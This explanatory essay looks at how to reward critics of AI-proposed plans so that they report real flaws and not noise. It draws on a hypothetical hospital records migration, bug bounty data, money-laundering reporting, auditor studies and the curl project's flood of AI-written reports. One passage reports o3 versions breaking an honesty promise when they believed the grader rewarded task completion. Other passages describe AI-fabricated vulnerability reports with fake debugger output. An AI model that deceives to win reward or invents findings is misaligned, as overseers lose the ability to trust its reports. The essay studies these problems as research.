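# How to reward critics of AI plans for real flaws rather than noise

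## What does a critic of an AI plan do, and what counts as a real flaw?

In AI oversight, a critic is a person or an AI model who looks for flaws in someone else's work. Often that work is a plan that an AI system proposes and a human reviewer must approve, change or reject. Reviewers turn to critics when a plan is too long or too technical for them to judge alone. The reviewer then has to work out which objections matter, and reward the critic in a way that does not simply encourage a longer list.

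Software developers already review plans from AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they draft plans with the agent and refine them before it writes any code, partly because a design is easier to change than code. When the same developers checked finished work, they relied heavily on the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. A reviewer who misses a flaw in the plan may therefore miss it in the finished work too.

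### A plan to move a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital wants to replace its electronic health record, the software that holds patients' charts and carries doctors' orders. An AI system proposes a 40-step plan, including copying the old records, connecting the laboratory, training the nurses, and switching over on a Saturday. The reviewer is the hospital's chief operating officer, who knows the wards well but knows very little about databases.

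Bates and Ratwani (2023), in *Electronic Health Record Transitions*, call such a switch "remarkably complicated" because the record connects to so many other systems, such as laboratory and radiology systems. Hospitals still struggle with it. In October 2026, patients of the Pittsburgh health system UPMC reported long waits and trouble with its app just after a switch (WPXI, *UPMC patients report problems with new electronic health record system*, 2026).

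VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, describes a worse case. One of the department's medical centres switched to a new record system in October 2020. Doctors there chose where to send each order from a drop-down menu, but some of the options matched no location that the software recognised. The software sent those orders to an "unknown queue" that staff did not know existed, while the doctor saw an order that looked complete. By June 2021 more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue. Clinical reviewers later counted 149 cases of harm to patients, two of them major. The first support ticket about lost orders came four days after the switch. A critic who had sent a test order to each destination on the menu might have found the fault beforehand.

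Nobody can draw up a complete list of such failures, and a list for AI agents would be even less complete. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work across many contexts without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. The chief operating officer therefore gives the 40 steps to a critic and asks what is wrong with them.

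### Real flaws and noise

A real flaw is a defect that exists and is serious enough that the reviewer would change the decision or the work because of it. Say that the hospital's plan has four:

- Step 9 copies the allergy lists but drops every entry that a doctor typed in free text, so a patient with a penicillin allergy may appear to have none.
- Step 14 merges any two records that share a name and a date of birth, and two different patients can share both.
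- Step 22 puts destinations on the order menu that the new system does not recognise.
- Step 31 turns off the old system three steps before anyone tests the link to the laboratory.

Although the example is invented, its risks are real. In *Impact of an Electronic Health Record Transition on Penicillin Allergy Documentation*, Brinkman, Hughes and colleagues (2026) reviewed the charts of 197 patients a year after a hospital switched record systems, looking for discrepancies in this kind of list. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* names corrupted data and mismatched patient records among the errors that arise when hospitals convert from one system to another.

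Noise consists of false, trivial and duplicate objections. An objection is false when the defect does not exist. For example, the critic warns that nobody backs up the old records, but step 6 is the backup. A trivial objection is true but too minor to matter to the decision, such as a complaint that the training handout in step 18 shows last year's login screen. A duplicate reports a flaw already on the reviewer's list. Duplicates can be hard to spot because the wording and even the step number may differ. "The copy in step 9 loses allergies" and "pharmacists in step 27 will get no allergy warnings" describe the same defect, and one repair fixes both.

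A true objection can still count as noise, because it takes the reviewer's time even if it matters little. Google advises its code reviewers to mark such comments "Nit", meaning a small thing that the programmer should technically do but that will not make much difference. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a week in May 2009 when hundreds of the company's engineers reviewed warnings from FindBugs, a tool that searches code for patterns that lead to bugs. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed a bug report for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but not worth fixing. Human reviewers produce a similar mix. In the studies that *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) brings together, roughly 75% of code review comments concern matters such as naming, readability and structure, and only the rest concern functional defects. That share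 is not a measure of noise, because some comments on structure do matter.

The Google article counts a warning as an "effective false positive" whenever the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, even if the fault was real and the developer just didn't understand the message. That rule is sensible for people who build tools and want others to use them, but for a hospital it is too generous to the reviewer. If an officer dismisses "some menu entries have no match" as a configuration detail, the lost orders still matter. An objection must be judged by what the reviewer would do if they understood it.

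Critics, too, can notice a defect but misjudge how much it matters. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on code fixes that looked right but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong fixes, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect that made the fix wrong. It may have judged that the task did not require the behaviour the defect affected, but the study did not settle whether this was the reason.

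### Precision, recall and triage

Triage means sorting incoming objections into real flaws and noise. On bug bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, triage is a separate job. Intigriti's *Submission states & close reasons* describes a triage team that tries to reproduce each reported flaw, checks whether it falls within the bounty's scope, and closes duplicates and invalid reports before the company sees them.

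Hospitals use a similar method called failure mode and effects analysis. A team lists the ways a process could go wrong and scores each one for how often it might occur, how severe the effects would be and how hard it would be to detect. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a priority number. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* covers two such exercises for new hospital software, one of them for a patient record system in a children's intensive care unit. The teams found 18 possible failures with priority numbers from 3 to 36, and a low number meant that no immediate action was needed. Larger processes take more work. *Failure mode and effects analysis* reports on a radiosurgery programme in which the team identified 409 possible failures and rated 106 of them high-risk. Evaluation and data collection alone took 120 hours of staff time, or about 18 minutes per failure.

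A critic's performance can be measured by its precision, the share of its objections that are real flaws, and its recall, the share of the real flaws that it reports. A critic can easily raise one at the expense of the other. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a critic rewarded only for precision has an incentive to stay silent, while one rewarded only for recall has an incentive to be verbose.

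Suppose two critics assess the hospital plan. Critic A raises 50 objections, including all four real flaws. Critic B raises two, one of which is real. Each objection takes the reviewer 15 minutes, which is close to the radiosurgery team's figure.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 50 | 2 |
| Real flaws reported (of 4) | 4 | 1 |
| Precision | 8% | 50% |
| Recall | 100% | 25% |
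| Reviewer's time | 12.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

Which critic is better depends on how much harm a missed flaw does. Critic A takes 12 more hours of the reviewer's time than B and finds three more flaws, so A is better if the average missed flaw does more harm than the loss of four hours' work. A is clearly better in a case like the veterans' hospital, where staff carried out 1,286 assessments of possible harm from the unknown queue. Even at 15 minutes each, those assessments would take over 320 hours, and that doesn't include the injury to patients. If a technician could fix the four flaws in an hour after the switch, B would be better.

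The calculation assumes that the reviewer reads everything and recognises each real flaw on sight. If the approval meeting is two hours away, the reviewer can get through only eight of A's 50 objections. If the objections are in no particular order, those eight will contain 0.64 real flaws on average, whereas B's whole list takes half an hour and contains one. A long list is therefore much more useful to a reviewer with limited time when the most serious flaws come first.

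Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into a single score, F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), where β sets how heavily recall counts. With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and B scores higher than A (0.33 to 0.15). With β = 2, recall counts more, and A scores higher than B (0.30 to 0.28). A hospital would have to choose β itself, based again on how much harm a miss would do.

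Real AI critics lie between these two extremes. Zhang and colleagues compared tools that comment on proposed code changes, and counted a comment as useful if the developer acted on it. In the spring of 2026, the most precise tool reached 75.5%, and another had the highest recall, 49.9%. The tools missed far more on large changes, so critics may also miss more flaws in long plans. Human experts judged a sample of 150 comments without seeing what the developers had done, and found that 60.7% identified real issues.

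Recall is harder to calculate than precision because it requires knowing how many real flaws there are in total. In the hospital example, the author supplied that number, four. The true number is hard to establish even for code. Zhang and colleagues report that each time experts reviewed the same 50 code changes again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed, with no sign that the list was nearly complete.

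### Reward as pay and as a training signal

A human critic works for money, reputation or the wish to be useful. An AI critic is instead trained with rewards through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model produces several responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A second term in the calculation keeps the model close to its starting point. If the rule gives one point for each objection that a checker accepts, training strengthens whatever habits of criticism collect the most points. The same rule could be used to set human critics' pay, so "reward" can cover both.

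The parallel is limited because a person can respond to a bonus by learning a new skill, while a model can only gain from responses it already produces occasionally. In an experiment by Clay and colleagues, a model that produced a target sentence about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never did, because it almost never produced the sentence and so got no reward. Giving credit for near misses can overcome this problem. Similarly, a critic that never looks at the order of steps in a plan will learn little from a reward given only for a confirmed fault in that order.

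Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can act in ways that earn reward without any internal notion of reward. But some models do come to aim at it. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and used invented documents to change what each version believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its output. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Models may therefore aim at reward more the longer their training has gone on.

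### Why bug bounties and lawsuits are useful evidence

Reward schemes for critics of AI plans are too new to have much of a record, but bug bounties and litigation have long ones. Companies have paid outsiders for reports of flaws since the 1990s, and the platforms that handle the reports label the outcomes. HackerOne's *Report States* uses labels close to the terms above. "Resolved" means that the flaw was real and the company has dealt with it, "informative" that the report is valid but needs no action, "duplicate" that the flaw had already been reported, and "not applicable" that the report contains no valid, reproducible issue. In litigation, which is older still, each side pays a professional to attack the other's case, a court decides, and the files often show who won and who bore the costs.

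Flaws are easier to prove in software, because a critic can often make the program fail. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* reports that of 232 reviews in which the Claude models rejected a code fix, 216 included a reproduction, either a specific input with its output or a command that the model had run. A reproduction did not always settle whether the fix was wrong. Some of the 232 rejections were false alarms, and most of those flagged behaviour that the official fix shared.

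A critic of a plan often can't run a test to prove an objection. The hospital can test the order menu on a copy of the system, but it can't make the Saturday switch twice to see whether nurses under pressure will go back to paper. Many objections to plans have no practical check. In that respect, a plan is closer to a lawsuit than to a program, because a judge must often choose between two accounts of something nobody can repeat. But a ruling is weaker proof than a crashed program, since the side that wins in court may be wrong.

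## Why does paying per flaw produce noise, and does paying nothing produce silence?

Suppose the hospital pays a bounty for each objection to its plan that the chief operating officer accepts. A critic notices that step 14 could merge two patients' records. A later step may separate them again, but the critic hasn't checked. The critic has to decide whether the objection is worth writing up.

Let b be the bounty, c the cost to the critic of writing up the objection, and p the probability that the officer accepts it. On average the critic earns pb and spends c, so objecting pays whenever

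p > c/b

A critic breaks even when the chance of success equals c/b, the cost of the write-up divided by the bounty. With a $500 bounty and a $100 write-up, that is 20%. If AI cuts the cost of the write-up to $1, it falls to 0.2%, and the critic gains on average by sending in an objection that has a one in 400 chance of success. Even before AI chatbots, scanning software could find some flaws at almost no cost per report, as Sridhar and Ng (2021) note in *Hacking for good*, a study of programmes on the HackerOne platform.

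The officer's time appears nowhere in the critic's sum. If each objection takes 15 minutes to triage, objections right at the break-even point have these costs:

| | Write-up costs $100 | Write-up costs $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even confidence | 20% | 0.2% |
| Objections per accepted flaw | 5 | 500 |
| Critic's spending per accepted flaw | $500 | $500 |
| Reviewer's time per accepted flaw | 1.25 hours | 125 hours |

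An actual pile of objections would be better than this, because it would also include some that the critic was sure of. A low threshold also isn't always bad for the hospital. Suppose the officer's 15 minutes are worth $50 and writing up an objection costs $1. An objection is then worth making if its chance of being real, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, exceeds $51. For a flaw that would do $10,000 of harm, the chance must exceed about 0.5%. For one that would do $1,000, it must exceed about 5%, which is 25 times the critic's own threshold.

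If a write-up costs $1, the hospital would have to cut the bounty to $5 to bring the break-even confidence back to 20%. Nobody would spend a day comparing two sets of allergy records for $5. The bounty has to pay for the search as well as the write-up, but the critic decides whether to object after the search is over, when its cost no longer affects the decision. So a bounty large enough to make people search will also make them report almost anything they see.

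Here, p is the probability that the officer accepts the objection, which may differ from the probability that the flaw is real. In the earlier example, the officer dismissed the fault in the order menu as a configuration detail. A critic who expects that reaction has little reason to report the fault and more reason to report something false that sounds alarming.

Bug bounties attract a lot of noise. Sridhar and Ng compare public programmes, which anyone can join, with private ones, which are by invitation. Public programmes engage 3.5 times as many hackers on average but receive roughly ten times as many invalid reports. Some of that gap must come from differences in skill, since companies choose whom to invite. Wang, Banchio and colleagues studied Google's programmes in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) and found that most reports lead to no confirmed bug, and that the vast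 majority of newcomers never find one.

### Inflated, rushed and lopsided reports

Bounties usually rise with severity, which gives critics a reason to exaggerate. Under the rates Google posted in July 2024, a flaw that lets an outsider run code on its servers earns up to $101,010 in the most sensitive applications and at most $5,000 in low-priority ones. Suppose a hospital pays $500 for a minor flaw and $5,000 for a critical one, and an officer who disagrees with the critic's label pays the lower amount. If calling a minor flaw critical works 5% of the time, the label adds $225 to the critic's expected pay, and the critic loses nothing if the officer rejects it. A critic who finds an outdated picture of the login screen therefore has reason to report it as a risk that nurses will be locked out on the day of the switch.

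Google limits this by letting its own staff set the final amount, with deductions for things like a poor report. But Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues found in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* that disputes over grading were among hunters' most prominent problems with the companies that pay them. The researchers heard only from hunters, so the finding doesn't show how often hunters overstated a bug's severity and how often companies understated it.

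Critics also have a reason to hurry. Sridhar and Ng explain that when two hackers find the same flaw, only the first to report it earns the bounty. Suppose a critic is 40% sure of a flaw and could check with a free one-day test. With a $500 bounty and a $100 write-up, reporting at once earns $100 on average. Testing first earns $160 on average if no rival reports the flaw that day, because the critic writes it up only if it is real. If the chance of a rival reporting first is above 37.5%, the critic does better to skip the test. With a $1 write-up, that threshold falls to 0.3%, because finding out that an objection is false saves the critic only $1.

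Hackers do crowd into new programmes. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries usually peaked within weeks of launch and then declined. Hackers may have been racing one another, or the easy bugs may simply have been found first. It also isn't clear that a company should try to eliminate duplicate reports. In the mathematical model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a company and outside hackers compete to find a single flaw, and policies that reduce duplicates can leave the company worse off.

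A subtler problem is that critics neglect whatever the bounty doesn't cover. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed it in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In a simple version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, and receives

pay = w + b<sub>1</sub>e<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>e<sub>2</sub>

where w is a fixed wage and b<sub>1</sub> and b<sub>2</sub> are the rates for each task. If the worker finds the two tasks equally tiring, all the effort goes to the one with the higher rate. An employer who can't measure the second task can't pay for it, so b<sub>2</sub> is zero, and any positive b<sub>1</sub> draws all the effort to the first. With a flat wage, the worker has no reason to favour either task and may be willing to divide the time as the employer asks. Flat pay can therefore be better than a bonus if the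 unmeasured task matters enough.

The hospital's officer can confirm from the documents that step 31 turns off the old system too early, so a bounty can cover that kind of flaw. It's much harder to measure how carefully a critic has thought about whether tired nurses will go back to paper. So a critic who is paid by bounty will look for more faults like the one in step 31.

Pay can strongly direct attention, as Google's bug bounties show. In July 2024 Google roughly tripled its maximum bounty for the most sensitive applications, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that experienced researchers then reported more top-tier bugs, but not more bugs overall. Google intended this shift, but a hospital that paid only for software faults would unintentionally draw attention to them in a similar way.

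### Fining critics for what they miss

Paying nothing for objections and fining the critic for every unreported flaw that later comes to light produces noise in the same way. Let F be the fine, and let p now be the probability that the flaw is real and someone catches the critic's omission. An objection saves the critic pF on average and costs c, so the critic should object whenever p exceeds c/F. If the reviewer combines a bounty with a fine, and p is the same for both, the threshold is c/(b + F). Adding a $500 fine to the $500 bounty cuts the break-even confidence on a $100 write-up from 20% to 10%.

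Banks face this kind of rule. They must report transactions that look like money laundering, and American regulators have fined them tens of millions of dollars for failing to do so, but banks pay no fine for reporting an innocent customer. Takáts (2006) models the result in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*.

In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction. Monitoring gives it a signal, usually correct, of whether the transaction is laundering, and the bank then decides whether to report. The bank can't convey everything it knows about the customer, so the government sees only whether a report has arrived. The government then decides how hard to investigate, and it fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report.

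Suppose that one transaction in ten is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a warning sign then has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one without has a 1 in 82 chance. Suppose also that monitoring costs $300, a report costs $100, and the government uncovers 2% of the laundering among transactions the bank doesn't report. In the model, the government investigates in proportion to the probability of laundering, so it uncovers 82% of the laundering among transactions the bank reports.

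With these numbers, a fine below about $177,000 is too small to make monitoring worthwhile for the bank. Between $177,000 and $410,000, the bank monitors and reports only the suspicious transactions, and the government uncovers 74% of all laundering. Above $410,000, the expected fine for not reporting a transaction with no warning sign exceeds the $100 cost of a report (1/82 × 2% × $410,000 = $100), so the bank reports everything, which Takáts calls "crying wolf". The government can then no longer tell which transactions are suspicious, and it uncovers only 16% of the laundering, the same share as if the bank reported nothing.

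Cheaper reports make it worse. If a report costs $1, the bank reports everything once the fine exceeds $4,100, but it still takes a fine of about $167,000 to make monitoring worthwhile. No fine can then produce careful, selective reports. In general, a suitable fine exists only if

m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ)

where m is the cost of monitoring, α the share of transactions that are laundering and δ the probability that the signal is right. In this example, monitoring must cost no more than 7.2 times as much as a report. Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which raises c; a deposit that a critic forfeits for a bad objection would work in a similar way.

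Takáts's American data fit the model. Fines and restitutions for money-laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of suspicious activity reports that banks filed annually grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly constant. The agency that receives the reports complained that banks were filing them whether or not the conduct was suspicious. But the figures cover less than a decade and have no comparison group, and the September 2001 attacks changed what investigators were looking for.

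Evidence from Europe is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) concluded that reporting rose in most countries while the quality of the information fell, but that the Netherlands avoided this. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after inspections, with other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. The design is stronger than Takáts's, but the finding doesn't contradict his model, in which a moderate penalty improves reporting and only an excessive one ruins it. The Italian inspections may have been moderate.

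### Auditors who look and find nothing

If both bounties and fines produce noise, a reviewer might prefer a critic with nothing at stake, though the usual objection is that such a critic won't look very hard. Auditors, who check companies' accounts for errors and fraud, are a useful test of this because their firms pay them a salary rather than a sum for each error. But their supervisors grade them, and following up a suspicious figure takes hours that the budget may not allow.

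Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, ran experiments on how supervisors grade auditors who follow up on possible misstatements. Supervisors rewarded appropriate follow-up when it uncovered a misstatement, but gave the auditor a significantly lower grade when there turned out to be an innocent explanation. This happened even when the supervisor had approved the extra work, according to *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I Incentives and Time*, a summary by IFAC, the international accountants' federation. Maksymov and Schaefer, in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, repeated the study and found the same penalty.

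An auditor who expects a reward R for finding a misstatement and a penalty L for a fruitless search gains on average from looking only when the probability of a find exceeds L/(R + L). This break-even probability is 50% when the reward and penalty are equal, and few suspicious figures are that likely to lead to a misstatement. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* cites a study of 160 audit samples in which nearly 60% contained no misstatement. Of the auditors in the paper's own experiment, 26% had never found a material misstatement in their careers.

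Researchers disagree about whether L is greater than zero. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments with practising auditors that separated the decision to investigate from its result and from the extra hours it took. They also found that supervisors gave higher grades to auditors who found a misstatement. But they interpret the difference as a bonus for success, because auditors who found nothing were no worse off for having looked, even when they went over budget. If that is right, auditors lose only their own effort by looking, though they may still hold back if they believe supervisors will punish them.

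Rewarding auditors for investigating can backfire. Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer tested rewards for "costly scepticism", their term for an appropriate follow-up that takes time and finds nothing. They gave 112 auditors with three to five years' experience a case in which a company's sales were growing while figures such as its number of customers were falling. Half learned at the start that they had received a good evaluation for costly scepticism earlier in the job. These auditors were less likely to act on the warning signs, according to NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021).

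According to the working paper, auditors in the rewarded group recognised that severe warning signs did not fit the company's account, but they chose not to act on that judgment and were less willing to tell their manager. They saw the reward as luck that was unlikely to recur, and decided to quit while they were ahead.

In a second experiment, with 36 auditors and 52 graduate students, the auditors reacted the same way, but the students became more likely to follow up. In a third, 71 students improved more when they learned that their supervisor consistently supported costly scepticism. The auditors had probably learned at work to expect no reward, and a single good evaluation didn't change their minds. Students in an experiment risk little by being sceptical, so consistent support might not work as well in a firm.

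False alarms make auditors less willing to investigate. In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment that varied how often a software tool gave practising auditors false warnings. With more false alarms, auditors were less sceptical when responding to the warnings. Consistent rewards made them more sceptical overall, but not when false alarms were frequent.

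Rarity can also make people miss things, whatever they are paid. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A critic who has read 30 sound steps of a plan may therefore be less likely to notice a flaw in the 31st.

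Some organisations assign a person to object. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared assigned devil's advocates with group members who sincerely disagreed. The sincere dissenters stimulated the group's thinking more. The experiment measured the effect on the rest of the group, so it doesn't show that the devil's advocates found fewer real flaws.

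### How much difference the size of a bounty makes

Bug bounties allow a more direct measurement. Sridhar and Ng studied HackerOne programmes that received over 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020. They estimated a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme, which means that doubling the bounty would bring in only about 7% to 15% more valid reports. They conclude that hackers care largely about things other than money, such as experience and reputation.

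Akgul and colleagues found that bug hunters considered pay and opportunities to learn the most important benefits of the work, and reputation among the least important. They asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had another 159 rate the items, and interviewed 24. Most of the 159 probably had recent public reports on the two largest bounty platforms, so the survey is weak evidence about people who report bugs for free.

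The two findings are compatible. Offering a bounty may persuade people to look for bugs, even if raising it doesn't lead them to find many more, especially if the easy ones are already gone. Sridhar and Ng's estimate is probably too low, because they could not account for each flaw's severity. It also doesn't cover a bounty of zero, since every programme in their data paid cash. Evidence on that has to come from a project that stopped paying, as the open-source tool curl did in 2026.

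The effect of higher bounties depends heavily on severity. Wang and colleagues examined 957 bugs that Google received in 2023 and 2024, before and after it raised its bounties. For all bugs together, they estimated an elasticity of 0.206, close to Sridhar and Ng's figure. For bugs in the most sensitive applications, it was 7.24. Google received about six of those in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after, while the average payment rose from $7,417 to $16,626. For reports that Google's staff marked as exceptionally good, the elasticity was 2.16.

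Such small numbers make the estimates imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval around 7.24 runs from 2.2 to 32. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, which may also have drawn attention. When the researchers left out cloud bugs, the increase in the total disappeared, but the increase in high-value bugs remained. They counted confirmed bugs rather than raw reports, so the study doesn't show how much extra noise the higher bounties attracted.

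The number of newcomers to Google's programme hardly changed after the increase, but a small group of them were very productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some bug hunters come across a bug while using a product and report it if the payment is worth the effort, while others hunt for a living and go where the pay is best. HackerOne's managers similarly told Sridhar and Ng that the best hackers respond to price but beginners hardly do.

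Some people will therefore report flaws even without pay. A nurse who spots a clash in the training schedule will probably mention it. But comparing the allergy records in two databases may take an expert several days, and the Google results suggest that such work depends heavily on pay. The hospital is likely to hear least from an employee who could do the comparison but expects a bad evaluation if the records match.

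## What happened when AI made bug reports cheap to write?

The hospital example's estimate of $1 per write-up may be too high. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), the Swedish programmer Daniel Stenberg cites a Contrast Security case in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents each. If an engineer spends half an hour on each finding, sorting them costs $128,000, or about $36 each. Contrast sells security tools, and the half-hour is an assumption, but even at three minutes per finding, sorting would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

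Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs inside phones, cars, televisions and much else. He estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations. He has written about curl's security reports for years, so readers can follow what happened as reports became easier to write.

### From report to payment

From April 2019 to January 2026, curl paid bounties for reports of vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit. Stenberg describes the process in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). A reporter explained the suspected flaw in a private submission on HackerOne. Someone on the seven-person security team replied, on average within an hour. The team then tested the claim by examining the code, running any demonstration the reporter had supplied and asking questions. This took from hours to several days, and most reports failed at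 this stage. If the flaw was real, the team and the reporter settled on its severity and worked out a first fix. curl later released a corrected version and published the flaw as a CVE, an entry in a worldwide catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

Reporters were paid at the end, and in the bounty's later years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into. A reporter got roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). Reporters normally rated their flaw several degrees more severe than the team did, and the team sometimes had to overrule them.

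By late 2024, curl had received 477 reports. The team confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs, while 311 were neither. Stenberg still called the bounty an astounding success. It brought in about one valid vulnerability report a month, and the team could usually dismiss the worst reports within a few minutes. Only 27 people had earned money from it, and one, Harry Sintonen, had earned more than a third of the total.

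### False reports that looked real

AI made false reports much harder to dismiss. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024) describes one that Stenberg received on the morning of 28 December 2023. A HackerOne user with a decent reputation reported a memory error in curl's code for WebSocket connections. The report was neatly written in proper English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and couldn't find the error. He asked the reporter where it was, got a series of hallucinated answers, and closed the case that afternoon.

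*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described a worse example from May 2025. The reporter claimed a new kind of attack on HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages, and included output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program as it runs. The function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the report.

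In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, while the number of reports rose. Reports without obvious signs of AI use also got worse, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled their authors.

The curl team tried several remedies. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. It also ridiculed them in public, which helped a little.

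Stenberg then ended the payments on 31 January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he wrote that the programme had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 in rewards. He hoped that without the money people would have less reason to submit "made up lies", and that the best researchers would keep reporting anyway. curl also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub's reporting tools were inadequate, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

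### Better reports, and twice as many

By April, reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, but 15–16% of them identified real vulnerabilities, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). That share was the same as in 2024 or slightly higher. Almost every reporter was using AI by then, yet invented reports had practically stopped.

Although precision rose, curl's team had more reports to reject in 2026 than at the height of the slop in 2025. Of every 100 reports in 2025, at most 5 were vulnerabilities and at least 95 were not. In 2026, at twice the rate and 15% precision, the team would receive 200 reports in the same length of time, of which 30 would be vulnerabilities and 170 would not. The team was therefore learning of at least six times as many vulnerabilities.

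Good reports also take longer to handle. The team can quickly reject a claim about a function that doesn't exist by looking for it. If the function exists and behaves oddly, they have to work out whether an attacker could exploit that behavior. If one could, they must also write a fix, find out when the bug entered the code and publish an advisory. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he spent almost all of his working time on them. Halfway to its next release, the project already had a record twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to publish.

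In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. One report still reached Stenberg's private email, and he ignored it. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers caught up on neglected work, and paying customers were not affected. Stenberg thought it unlikely that attackers had gained anything from the pause, but he did not yet know, and harm from the delay might not show up for months.

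Reports kept coming after the pause, at about ten a day during one week in October, according to Stenberg's newsletter of 24 October 2026. From 26 October, curl asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and kept only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained that outsiders could then help assess and repair the minor flaws, though attackers would also have slightly longer to exploit them.

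Someone might post a serious flaw in public, thinking it minor, but Stenberg considered this unlikely because reporters almost never understate what they find. The team had also discussed dismissing all low-severity reports, but the CVE system has an appeals process, so another body could have issued the entries anyway. Stenberg decided instead to be stricter about what counted as a vulnerability. Many of the new reports described strange combinations of settings that no user was likely to try.

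Two days after announcing the change, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that he no longer called the reports "slop" because they were usually correct, though much too long. AI had become good at demonstrating that a fault was real, he said, but it was still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, as were human reporters.

### Forty-five findings in one email

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source software for vulnerabilities, gave curl its most serious report of the year and a very long list of minor ones.

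On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the scanner to find a flaw in how curl uploads files. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl later used memory it had already freed. The server could fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, make curl run an attacker's code. Stenberg explains in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) that an attack would need a long list of conditions, including an upload of about 135 kilobytes, and that a crash was more likely. The team still rated the flaw high, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. It confirmed the report within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks.

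Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November gives this discovery as the reason curl enrolled in the scanner programme. On 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of them rated medium and the rest low. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team set aside. Stenberg published the verdicts on the 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026):

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one that the scanner had rated medium.
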